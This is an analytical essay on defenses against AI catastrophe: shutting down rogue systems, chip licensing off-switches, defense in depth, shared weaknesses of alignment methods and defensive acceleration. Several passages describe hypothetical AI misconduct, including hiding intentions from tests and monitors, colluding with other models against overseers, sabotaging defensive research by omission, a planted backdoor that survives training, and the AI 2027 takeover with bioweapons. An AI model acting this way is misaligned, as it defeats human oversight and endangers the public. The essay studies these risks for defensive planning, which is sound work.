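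These conclusions support the fourth premise, but only for the worst case. Vermeer looks for measures with global reach, so he leaves out the more practical ones, such as cutting power to particular data centers and isolating parts of a network. He also excludes attempts to deter or persuade the system, as well as military strikes and microwave weapons, which he judged hard to use on a global scale. Many governments might achieve more by taking local measures together than one government could alone, and he recommends that they prepare to work together this way.

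A highly capable system may also need rarer hardware than the small models in Palisade's replication test did. If it needed thousands of specialized chips to be dangerous, shutting down a few hundred large data centers could greatly weaken it even if some copies remained. Such a shutdown would become less effective as models became more efficient.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Deciding what to shut down could be as hard as shutting it down. In Robot Insurgency, the RAND exercise about a large cyberattack, players acted as members of the National Security Council advising the US president. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times in 2025. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials; the rest were analysts.

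At first the players learned that attacks on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. If China was responsible, they considered the attacks an act of war and wanted to prepare for further moves around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly prepare for conflict with China and seek its help at the same time. A shutdown that depends on international cooperation may therefore have to wait until investigators find the culprit, while the system continues to spread.

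Some steps made sense regardless of who was responsible. Players wanted to isolate data centers that might be compromised, protect important infrastructure and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could arrange a large shutdown with the companies that own them. With nothing better available, they started from the government's general list of critical infrastructure sectors.

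A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide. They proposed counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some suggested asking the public to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. The players' pessimism is weak evidence about whether a shutdown could work, because the agents' worldwide spread was a premise of the scenario. It is better evidence of how little the government had prepared, since the players knew of no plan they could use.

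### Off-switches in chips

Several researchers have proposed building controls into AI chips so that people could stop a system without knowing where it was. The simplest design is a chip that turns off when it receives a signed command, but a rogue system could block the command by disconnecting the chip from the network.

A license avoids this problem. Kulp and colleagues described a licensing scheme in a 2024 RAND paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, mainly as a way to enforce export controls. The chip works only while it has a valid, cryptographically signed license, and it stops or slows down when the license expires. To shut down a system, the authority stops renewing the licenses of the chips it runs on. Disconnecting a chip from the network doesn't prevent the shutdown, because the chip then can't receive a new license.

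The speed of a shutdown depends on the length of the license. If licenses last 30 days and expire at evenly spread times, the affected chips keep working for an average of 15 days after renewals stop. With one-day licenses, the average falls to half a day, but a failure of the licensing service lasting more than a day would stop every chip that relied on it, including those used by hospitals and defenders.

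Attackers could also target a license system. Someone who stole the signing key could license their own chips, and someone who disabled the renewal service could shut down everyone else's. Splitting the key among five organizations makes theft harder, but if all five have to sign every renewal, an attacker can stop renewals by disabling one. Requiring signatures from any three of the five would be a compromise. The Robot Insurgency players had similar worries about switches in robots and other machines, and some thought the switches would have to be physical parts of the equipment.

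Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes off-switches. Its security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that they would create a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. He pointed to the Clipper chip, designed in the US in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while letting the government decrypt them. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing off-switches, because foreign customers may not buy chips that the US government could turn off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspicions that its H20 chip could be tracked and disabled remotely, which Nvidia denied.

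As of late 2026, no government appears to require an off-switch in AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of both US parties introduced in May 2025, focuses on verifying where exported chips are, so that officials can catch smugglers. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that helps data-center operators monitor their chips, including where they are, but cannot turn them off. Knowing where chips are would still help people who wanted to cut their power.

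Even if a government adopted licenses now, chips already in use would keep working without them for years. A small model can also run on gaming hardware or on chips from a country that refuses to take part. Off-switches would therefore be most useful against systems that need large numbers of new, specialized chips.

### What a shutdown costs

A respirator mainly inconveniences the person wearing it. The larger shutdowns affect everyone, including the people trying to respond.

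| Measure | What it stops | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Respirator | Most particles the wearer would inhale | The wearer, who is less comfortable |
| Lockdown | Most contact between people | Workers, businesses and schoolchildren |
| Cutting power to one data center | The copies running there | The center's other customers |
| Refusing chip licenses | Systems on licensed chips | Other users of those chips |
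| Worldwide internet shutdown | Much of the spread and coordination | Banks, hospitals, emergency services and nearly everyone else |
| Nuclear pulse | An unknown share of computers | Everyone who needs electricity, with a risk of nuclear war |

The higher these costs are, the surer people have to be that a system is dangerous before they act. Suppose a system has probability *p* of being dangerous, would do harm *H* if it were, and a shutdown that costs *C* would prevent a share *e* of that harm. Judged by average results, the shutdown is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *C* / (*e* × *H*). In an invented example, if stopping a test costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage, the chance of danger has to be above 0.1 percent. If an internet shutdown costs $1 trillion and would prevent half of $10 trillion in damage, the chance has to be above 20 percent. Officials would need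 much stronger evidence for the internet shutdown, and would have to gather it while the system was spreading.

A lockdown is the closest biological equivalent of an internet shutdown, since both interrupt ordinary life to slow something that spreads. The lockdowns of 2020 were extremely costly, but they were bearable because power, food supplies and the internet kept working, and many people could do their jobs from home. An internet shutdown would take away much of this support.

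A lockdown can also end an outbreak, because most infected people recover or die within weeks. New Zealand stopped local transmission of COVID-19 this way in 2020. Dormant copies of an AI model don't expire, so during an internet shutdown people would have to find the copies and patch the machines they had broken into. Patching would be harder than usual, because people normally download patches from the internet.

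## Defense in depth and failures that layers share

No single defense against AI, including shutdown, is reliable enough to depend on alone. Nuclear engineers have long faced the same problem and use defense in depth, arranging several layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Several mediocre layers can be safer than one very good one, as long as they don't fail together.

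### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows humanity to survive a global catastrophe and recover. The probability that a particular risk leads to extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

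Here *c* is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, *g* is the probability that it gets past response given that it got past prevention, and *e* is the probability that it gets past resilience given that it got past both.

Halving any of the three factors halves *p*, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which factor they can halve most cheaply. People could do little to contain the effects of a large asteroid after it struck, so they should spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. For risks that every layer has a fair chance of stopping, a large budget should cover all three layers, because cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out.

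The "if" in the definitions of *g* and *e* matters because the threats that get past one layer are not typical. Suppose nine attackers in ten are amateurs, who get past any layer 1 percent of the time, and the tenth is an expert, who gets past it half the time. Averaged over all attackers, prevention and response each fail 5.9 percent of the time. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate that 0.35 percent of attackers get past both. But about 85 percent of those who get past prevention are experts, so response fails against 43 percent of those who reach it. The true figure is 2.5 percent, about seven times as high.

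A very capable AI system could make several layers of defense fail together, because its skill at planning and deception might help it get past every layer that depends on outwitting it.

The last layer may also be weaker against AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a pandemic might miss isolated communities because it spreads through people. A hostile AI agent might deliberately look for survivors and anticipate their plans.

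### One cause, several failures

Suppose three layers each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. Then suppose half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, which occurs 5 percent of the time and defeats all three. Each layer still fails 10 percent of the time, but all three now fail together about 5 percent of the time, fifty times as often as before. In the formula, *c* is still 10 percent, but *g* rises to 53 percent and *e* to 95 percent.

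Adding more layers with the same weakness would barely help, just like adding more approvers who would all fall for the same argument. Making the shared cause half as common would cut the risk to about 2.5 percent.

Engineers call the failure of several safeguards from a single cause a common-cause failure. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed knocked out all but one of the 13 backup generators. As a simple example of avoiding such failures, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest not storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

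### What biological defenses share

Biological defenses work by different physical means. A vaccine prepares the immune system, a respirator filters air, and far-UVC damages microbes. A mutation that helps a virus escape a vaccine doesn't help it get through a filter. Mirror bacteria might evade both the immune system and genetic sequencing, but a respirator would still filter them out.

However, people have to make these defenses, pay for them and use them. A severe pandemic could keep workers away from the factories that make filters, vaccines and laboratory supplies. Governments may also restrict exports of scarce goods, as dozens did in 2020 with masks and other medical products. Equipment that people already have avoids both problems.

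The layers also depend on public cooperation. A person who distrusts health officials may refuse both a mask and a vaccine. Every layer needs political support too. In the United States, Congress sets the budgets for developing, buying and storing countermeasures, so losing its support could weaken all three.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for conditions that weaken many defenses. Their examples include bad global governance and regional wars, which make it harder for countries to cooperate against any threat.

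One layer can also interfere with another. Travel restrictions might slow the spread of a disease but delay research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyze such interactions, so their formula shows how to combine the three probabilities but not how closely they are linked.

### What AI defenses share

An AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters to block those it doesn't refuse, and monitor what it does. Outside the company, patched software and offline backups limit the damage if all of this fails. The first three of these four layers have a lot in common.

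Layers of AI safeguards may rely on the same model family. If a developer uses one of its models to monitor another, both may have learned the same mistakes from similar training. The two models might also cooperate against the people relying on the monitor. A monitor from another company would be more independent, though leading developers train their models on much of the same text.

The same developer usually runs all three layers, so pressure to release a product quickly can weaken them all at once. The purpose of a test can also weaken them together. This may have happened in OpenAI's ExploitGym test, where the purpose affected both the safeguards and the staff's response to alarms.

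Layers can also rest on the same false assumption, such as that a model is honest. Safety tests, live monitoring and incident investigations all become less informative if the model hides its intentions. A developer that assumed honesty could therefore get reassuring results from all three and treat them as independent confirmation.

Once someone else has a copy of a model's weights, only the defenses outside the company remain. Those defenses are more independent of one another because many organizations run them, but less so if the organizations all build them with the same AI tools, especially if those tools might sabotage the work.

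### Alignment techniques that fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far alignment techniques share their weaknesses. They chose seven:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another model does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
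- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one learns what the supervisor meant and not its mistakes.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
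- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker models, then uses the combined work to train a stronger model, and repeats the process.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

They then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. Developers might be unwilling to use it because of the expense or any loss of performance. AI might become extremely capable or improve in a sudden leap. A model might learn early in training to fake good behavior. Several models might collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging an answer might be about as hard as producing it. Good behavior in training might not carry over to new situations.

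"Yes" in the table means that the technique may fail under that condition.

| Technique | Cost | Capability leap | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
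| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |

Dung and Mai write in their summary that iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but in their discussion they write that it may be prone to both, so the table lists these as unclear.

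Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, the three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods, have nearly the same weaknesses. The last two share six, and human feedback has five of those. A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues also suggests that training methods can share weaknesses. They planted a hidden behavior that appeared only when the model's instructions contained a particular trigger, and three standard training methods together failed to remove it.

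Debate and representation engineering, by contrast, share only one clear weakness, poor generalization to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them. They knew of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate, and nobody has shown that the two techniques work well together.

They also argue that a less reliable technique can be a better addition if it fails under different conditions. Suppose an existing layer fails 10 percent of the time. If a second layer fails 5 percent of the time, and only when the first also fails, there is a 5 percent chance that both fail. That chance drops to 2 percent with a second layer that fails 20 percent of the time but independently of the first.

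The table doesn't give the numbers needed for such a calculation. "Yes" means only a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques marked "Yes" might fail at different times or with very different probabilities. The count of shared weaknesses also depends on how Dung and Mai divided the conditions. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, is based on theory and earlier studies and covers only a sample of techniques.

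They also left out monitoring, safety tests and governance. These might catch a model whose training had failed, so overlap among training techniques doesn't show that all of a developer's defenses would fail together. But several techniques applied to one model still produce a single model, so they are more like two attempts to improve the same mask than like two people each wearing a mask.

### Society as another layer

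The *International AI Safety Report* treats society's resilience as one layer of defense in depth. Bengio and colleagues use "resilience" more broadly than Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do, to mean a society's ability to resist a shock, keep vital services running during it, recover afterward and adapt to reduce future harm. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login helps a company resist a cyberattack, and rewards for better security help companies adapt.

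Societal resilience, as the report defines it, covers parts of all three layers in the extinction formula, so adding it as a fourth factor would count some defenses twice. DNA screening, for example, counts as resistance in the report but as prevention in the formula.

The efforts that Bengio and colleagues call uneven and largely untested range from fairly mature procedures for responding to cyberattacks to early-stage tools for detecting AI-generated content. There is little evidence of how well most of these measures would work against AI risks. Success against ordinary hackers or natural epidemics is encouraging, but it doesn't show that several measures would hold at once against an attacker looking for a weakness they share.

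Recovery in one place can depend on recovery in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital with perfect backups could have the same problem if its technicians had no power or telephones.

Organizations tend to spend too little on resilience because most of the benefit goes to others. The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants for protecting societal systems total up to £4 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to AI resilience and other causes. But the foundation owns a large share of OpenAI, so an AI disaster that ruined the company could shrink the money available to respond.

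### Measuring a country's preparedness

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* attempts to measure each country's resilience to AI risks using three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health. Coping capacity covers what a country can use right after a shock, including emergency services, medical stockpiles and cybersecurity staff. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as security standards and screening of DNA orders.

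The researchers tried the framework on Australia using public data, though up-to-date information was often hard to find. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could help make chemical or biological weapons, and cybersecurity across government. They didn't calculate an overall score, and they couldn't tell whether Australia was prepared enough without an agreed standard or comparable results for other countries. They describe the framework as a preliminary input to wider risk assessments.

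National indicators can also miss small weaknesses that matter in a crisis, such as the inbox that delayed OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach. Because the framework scores each capacity separately, a country might do well on emergency services, hospitals and cybersecurity even if all three relied on the same telephone network. The researchers acknowledge that such dependencies are hard to observe. The framework could usefully add exercises that switch off one shared service and record what else stops.

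### Preparing for ordinary AI accidents

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that prevention alone is not enough because AI accidents may become a normal part of life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Perrow gives the example of two failures that together start a fire and silence the fire alarm.

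Jackson sees resilience as a competitive advantage as well as a safety measure. He argues that a country's long-run success depends on how much benefit it keeps after subtracting the costs of AI accidents. Suppose AI brings the leading country $100 billion a year in benefits and $98 billion in damage, a net gain of $2 billion. A second country gets the same technology ten years later but suffers 5 percent less damage, so it gains $6.9 billion a year. Its cumulative gain passes the leader's about four years after it starts. The dollar amounts are invented, but the 5 percent advantage comes from Jackson's own illustration. The second country catches up this quickly only because the damage nearly cancels out the benefits. If accidents were rare and did little damage, being first would matter more.

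He compares the measures he recommends to firebreaks, the strips of cleared land that stop a forest fire from spreading. A company can limit what its AI agents can access and how many actions they can take per hour. Operators of power grids and communications networks can keep manual controls or older equipment that works without AI. A household can keep some money in an account that its AI assistant can't reach. Such fallbacks cost money and make systems less efficient, so there is constant pressure to remove them.

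Security products can become a shared cause of failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Jackson cites the incident to show how one company's mistake can spread through its customers. This risk also discourages spending on protection, because a careful company can still suffer from a careless supplier's mistakes. He suggests that companies work together on protection or that governments take the lead.

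Most of these measures, such as offline backups, work even when no one knows who caused an incident. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise couldn't tell at first who was responsible.

Jackson also applies the argument to disease. COVID-19 showed the limits of prevention. He expects countries facing an AI-assisted biological attack would need resilience to get through the early months, before other responses were ready. He warns that building resilience may be even harder now than before the pandemic.

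In a second RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related case for national security. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster during the race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The idea comes partly from the Cold War, when developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry made conflict less likely.

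Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios, in which AI threatens human survival. His approach works best for accidents that are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to leave most of society intact. A company can restore its systems from backups while its suppliers, banks and power stations keep running. If an AI system disrupted all of them at once, each organization's fallback plan might depend on help from others that were also trying to recover.

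## Defensive acceleration and the time it needs

Many defenses that could limit a catastrophe have not been built or installed in sufficient numbers. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, means speeding up technologies that favor defenders, rather than slowing or speeding up all technology. It works only if the defenses are in place before attackers get the capabilities those defenses guard against, and AI may leave little time to build and install them.

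### From Bostrom to Buterin

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, holding back dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. If a vaccine against all influenza viruses arrives five years before cheap tools for designing new strains, the world is safer than if the vaccine arrives five years after the tools, even though the world ends up with both in either case.

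Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. They favor safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous in itself, and defensive technologies, which limit the harm it can do. They also favor substitutes that offer similar benefits at less risk, such as solar panels in place of coal. This approach requires a funder to predict a technology's effects and change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even when a dangerous technology is already spreading.

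Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a much wider audience with his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". 80,000 Hours noted that the essay won praise both from people who wanted to speed up AI and from people who wanted to slow it down. Buterin pictured humanity as a traveler with a bear behind and a fork in the road ahead, in danger from both standing still and taking the wrong road.

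The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) adds to Bostrom's principle the condition that the defenses must not give more power to a central authority. He worries that the authority may itself cause the disaster, and mentions the disputed possibility that government-funded virus research started the COVID-19 pandemic. Bostrom has been more willing to consider central control. In 2019 he described an extreme response to very destructive technologies, in which everyone would wear a device that constantly uploads video and sound.

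A technology suits d/acc only if it favors defenders even when attackers have it too, as an air filter does. Weapons are harder to judge, and Buterin is wary of them. Ukraine, which barely has a navy, cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but a country with worse motives could use similar weapons later. A defensive advantage can also disappear. The Mohists of ancient China helped cities build better walls, which reduced the toll of invasions until siege weapons improved.

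The technology also has to be ready in time, and people have to install it. In a 2024 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin complained that everyone agrees in theory that rooms should have air filters or germicidal light, but hardly anyone is installing them. He thought governments could fund many such measures for at most $5 billion, without coercion.

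### The reply to AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has one ending in which an AI system called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They infect people without causing symptoms until a chemical spray triggers them. Drones then hunt down the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that the scenario gives one side enormous new powers and the other almost none. By 2029, people in the scenario have cures for cancer and aging but still can't protect themselves from an infection. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

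In biology, he relies on clean air, instant tests, stronger immune defenses and sequencing that would detect a quietly spreading pathogen. He doesn't expect these defenses to give people an easy victory, and he accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. He admits that his biological arguments don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones, though he doubts that either could bring a sudden, complete victory.

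He expects software security to favor defenders in the end, because developers will use AI to find every serious flaw before they release a program. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than mainstream expert opinion. Part of his evidence is a trend in bug rates from an AI-generated survey, which is weak support for such a large claim. The unfixed flaws that AI found in Linux and other open-source software in 2026 suggest that the transition could be dangerous even if he is right about the outcome.

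To counter persuasion, Buterin wants people to use more varied sources of information and to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and act in their interests. A Taiwanese app already runs on users' phones to check messages for scams and rumors. Giving everyone such an assistant would take a long time, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and a few people at important companies.

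All this depends on three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
2. The leading AI can't hack every other country's or city's defenses at once.
3. It doesn't control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

Buterin thinks the first precondition may or may not hold, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. The other two mean that his biological defenses depend on successful defenses against hacking and persuasion. A filter with no network connection keeps working if the second precondition fails, but networked sensors and test results might no longer be reliable.

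### Testing the factor of 18

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Telling infected people immediately so they can quarantine could cut it by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to immune defenses in the airways by a factor of 1.5. If the three effects are independent, together they would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Measles has a reproduction number (R) of around 15 in a population without immunity, so R would fall to 15/18, or about 0.8, and an outbreak would shrink.

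That result requires the measures to be everywhere. If a share *u* of transmission happens where they are absent, the reproduction number becomes

*R* × (*u* + (1 − *u*)/18)

If half of transmission happens in homes, or in countries that can't afford the equipment, R for measles is 15 × (0.5 + 0.5/18), or about 7.9.

| R without the measures | R with full coverage | R with half of transmission uncovered | Largest uncovered share at which the outbreak shrinks |
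|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 3.2 | 12% |
| 15 | 0.83 | 7.9 | 1.2% |

For a disease like measles, the gaps can hardly exceed 1 percent of transmission. A virus like the original strain of the coronavirus, with R near 3, allows much larger gaps.

The individual factors are also uncertain. Good filters or far-UVC lamps can cut the concentration of virus in a room to a quarter, but infections may not fall by as much. If doses arrive at random, someone who inhales five infectious doses on average has a 99 percent chance of infection, and someone with a quarter of that exposure still has a 71 percent chance. The trials in care homes found no clear benefit from cleaner air.

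The factors are also not fully independent. A person who tests positive and stays home no longer infects colleagues, so office filters add nothing there. The rest of the household is now at risk and may have no filter. Buterin presents his figures as rough and thinks better technology could exceed them, but containing measles would already take nearly the whole factor of 18.

His *d/acc* essay imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which only about 60 percent of people follow basic precautions, such as putting on a mask when a pocket air tester beeps. That is enough because filters in most buildings have already greatly reduced transmission. Viliam, a commenter on LessWrong, expected far lower adoption, with under 1 percent of people prepared by 2027. He suggested that an AI could make preparation unfashionable and keep a list of everyone who had bought equipment. Both would be harder if filters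 were a standard part of buildings, because nobody would have to choose to buy one.

### Defenses that the attacker would build

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), the scenario's lead author, answers Buterin point by point on LessWrong. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, that a friendly AI could help people prepare quickly enough, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he described. But in his scenario nobody has a friendly AI. The leading company wrongly believes that its system is aligned, and by 2028 the company has absorbed or driven out its competitors.

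Abram Demski, another commenter, pointed out that the defenses would then come from the systems they were meant to stop. If a defense could block a takeover, the AI systems could make a poor version of it or fail to invent it. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

This objection is much weaker for simple defenses that people build early, such as respirators and filters, than for the advanced defenses Buterin imagines, such as a wearable device that makes and injects treatments. People might be unable to tell a good device of that kind from a bad one.

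Davidson, a researcher who studies rapid AI progress, suggested a way to catch sabotage by an AI. A company would ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts write their own list separately. If the experts listed an excellent project that the AI had left out, the company would have evidence that the AI was holding back and could train it to stop. Davidson admitted that companies probably wouldn't make this much effort and that it might not help much if they did.

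Kokotajlo thought the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. People would disagree about which projects mattered, so the gaps would prove nothing. He compared this with OpenAI's governance. Outside experts could list ten reforms that would keep the company from gaining too much power. Even if OpenAI had adopted none, few people would take that as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company's staff have far more power over their AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI.

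The method therefore works best for people who are already suspicious, and only against sabotage by omission. Comparing lists can reveal a missing idea, but not a hidden flaw in a design the AI provided.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, raised an objection that doesn't depend on sabotage. He asked why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots started encouraging them. He also noted that even COVID-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, or to invest heavily in fast defenses. The US government did order a pause in funding for some of that research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. His examples are good evidence against assuming that people will build defenses just because they can, though they don't show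 that defenses are impossible.

### How much a six-month lead matters

Kokotajlo expects a friendly AI that is six months behind a hostile one to lose. Whether he is right depends partly on how fast both are improving. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if their abilities double every year, and 64 times as capable if they double every month. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, while faster growth widens it.

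Davidson replied that physical construction would take years. A hostile AI can't take over with robots and factories it hasn't built, so a system that is six months behind might still help people in time. This argument is plausible for an attack that needs a large robot army, but less reassuring for a biological attack, which needs far less equipment. The same shortages of workers and materials would also delay the installation of filters.

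Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a careful company back by more than that. Finnveden added that if all the leading systems were misaligned, they might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson thought one of them might prefer to inform on the others for a reward, since people can use courts and contracts to make credible promises, but Finnveden doubted people would offer enough.

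Defenses that block a sudden attack might fail in a longer conflict. Kokotajlo gave the example of a France whose computers and power grid could resist any hacker, but which would still face a huge force of robots and drones made in the United States and China. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. Kokotajlo agreed where that is possible, but noted that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't practical.

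Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more hopeful about biology. In an interview recorded in January 2026, he told Wiblin that even a superintelligence would need DNA, a laboratory and people able to work in it. He considers access controls useful but insufficient, and doubts that safeguards inside models will keep working in the long run. He called defensive acceleration the most robust approach and the least explored. Wiblin accepted that countermeasures might be futile against an AI that went from human level to vastly beyond it within weeks. If AI improves gradually, however, each added obstacle makes an attack less attractive, perhaps enough to deter the system from trying.

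### Strength in one domain and weakness in another

Buterin argued in the 2024 interview that an advantage for attackers in one field need not be a disaster, because defense in other fields can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, he said, but it isn't clear that war as a whole now favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. A commenter on a forum copy of the interview objected that good computer security doesn't make up for weak biodefense, and that modern war heavily favors offense because of nuclear weapons.

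Both can be right, depending on how an attack works. In a hypothetical example, an attacker must get a pathogen from a laboratory and then release it. Hacking the laboratory works 20 percent of the time, and so does deceiving an employee. The attacker tries both, so the chance of getting the pathogen is 36 percent. If half of releases succeed, the attack has an 18 percent chance of success.

If better computer security cuts the chance of a successful hack to 2 percent, the overall risk falls from 18 percent to about 11. If hacking were the only way in, the risk would fall from 10 percent to 1. Cleaner air and respirators that cut the chance of a successful release from 50 percent to 5 would reduce the overall risk to 1.8 percent, because every version of the attack depends on the release.

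Strong defenses in one domain therefore compensate for weak defenses in another when an attack has to get through both, but they help very little when an attacker can target only the weaker domain.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defenses.

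The buffer exists because training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while reaching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. Someone who wants to attack a power grid or make a dangerous virus needs only a fixed level of ability. Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Eventually governments would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

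Nuclear controls have been easier to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes them as enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Toner concludes that trying to permanently stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading would be intrusive and ineffective. She would rather delay its spread temporarily and use the time.

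Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new capabilities private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. In 2025, Toner thought the forecast was already clear for models that help novices create known pathogens, so work on defenses should start at once. But in January 2026, Moulange said that he and his colleagues hadn't found good evidence that AI helps novices much, though they were finding such evidence for people with more training, such as PhD students in biology. A useful forecast therefore has to identify who will gain a capability as well as when.

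Toner limits her argument to misuse. She has much less confidence that adaptation would work against AI systems more capable than people, because nobody has experience with that problem. She also warns that a new technique could make models that are already public much more dangerous, which would leave no buffer.

### Four months against several years

In May 2026 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months. If a defense takes *D* months to put in place and dangerous models become widely available *L* months after they first appear, work on the defense has to start *D* − *L* months before they first appear. The next table applies this to a four-month lag.

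| Defense | Time to put in place | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|
| A software patch, from private report to installation | 3 to 5 months | Up to 1 month |
| Respirators for 16 million vital workers, bought in a hurry | About 1 year | About 8 months |
| Respirators, improvised shelters and detection, on the schedule in *The Four Pillars* | About 2 years | About 20 months |
| Better ventilation, if owners wait to replace old equipment | 15 to 20 years | Nearly the whole time |

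The last row assumes that ventilation equipment lasts 15 to 20 years, so only 5 to 7 percent of buildings would improve each year. Portable air cleaners are much faster to install, which is one reason to stockpile them instead of waiting for builders.

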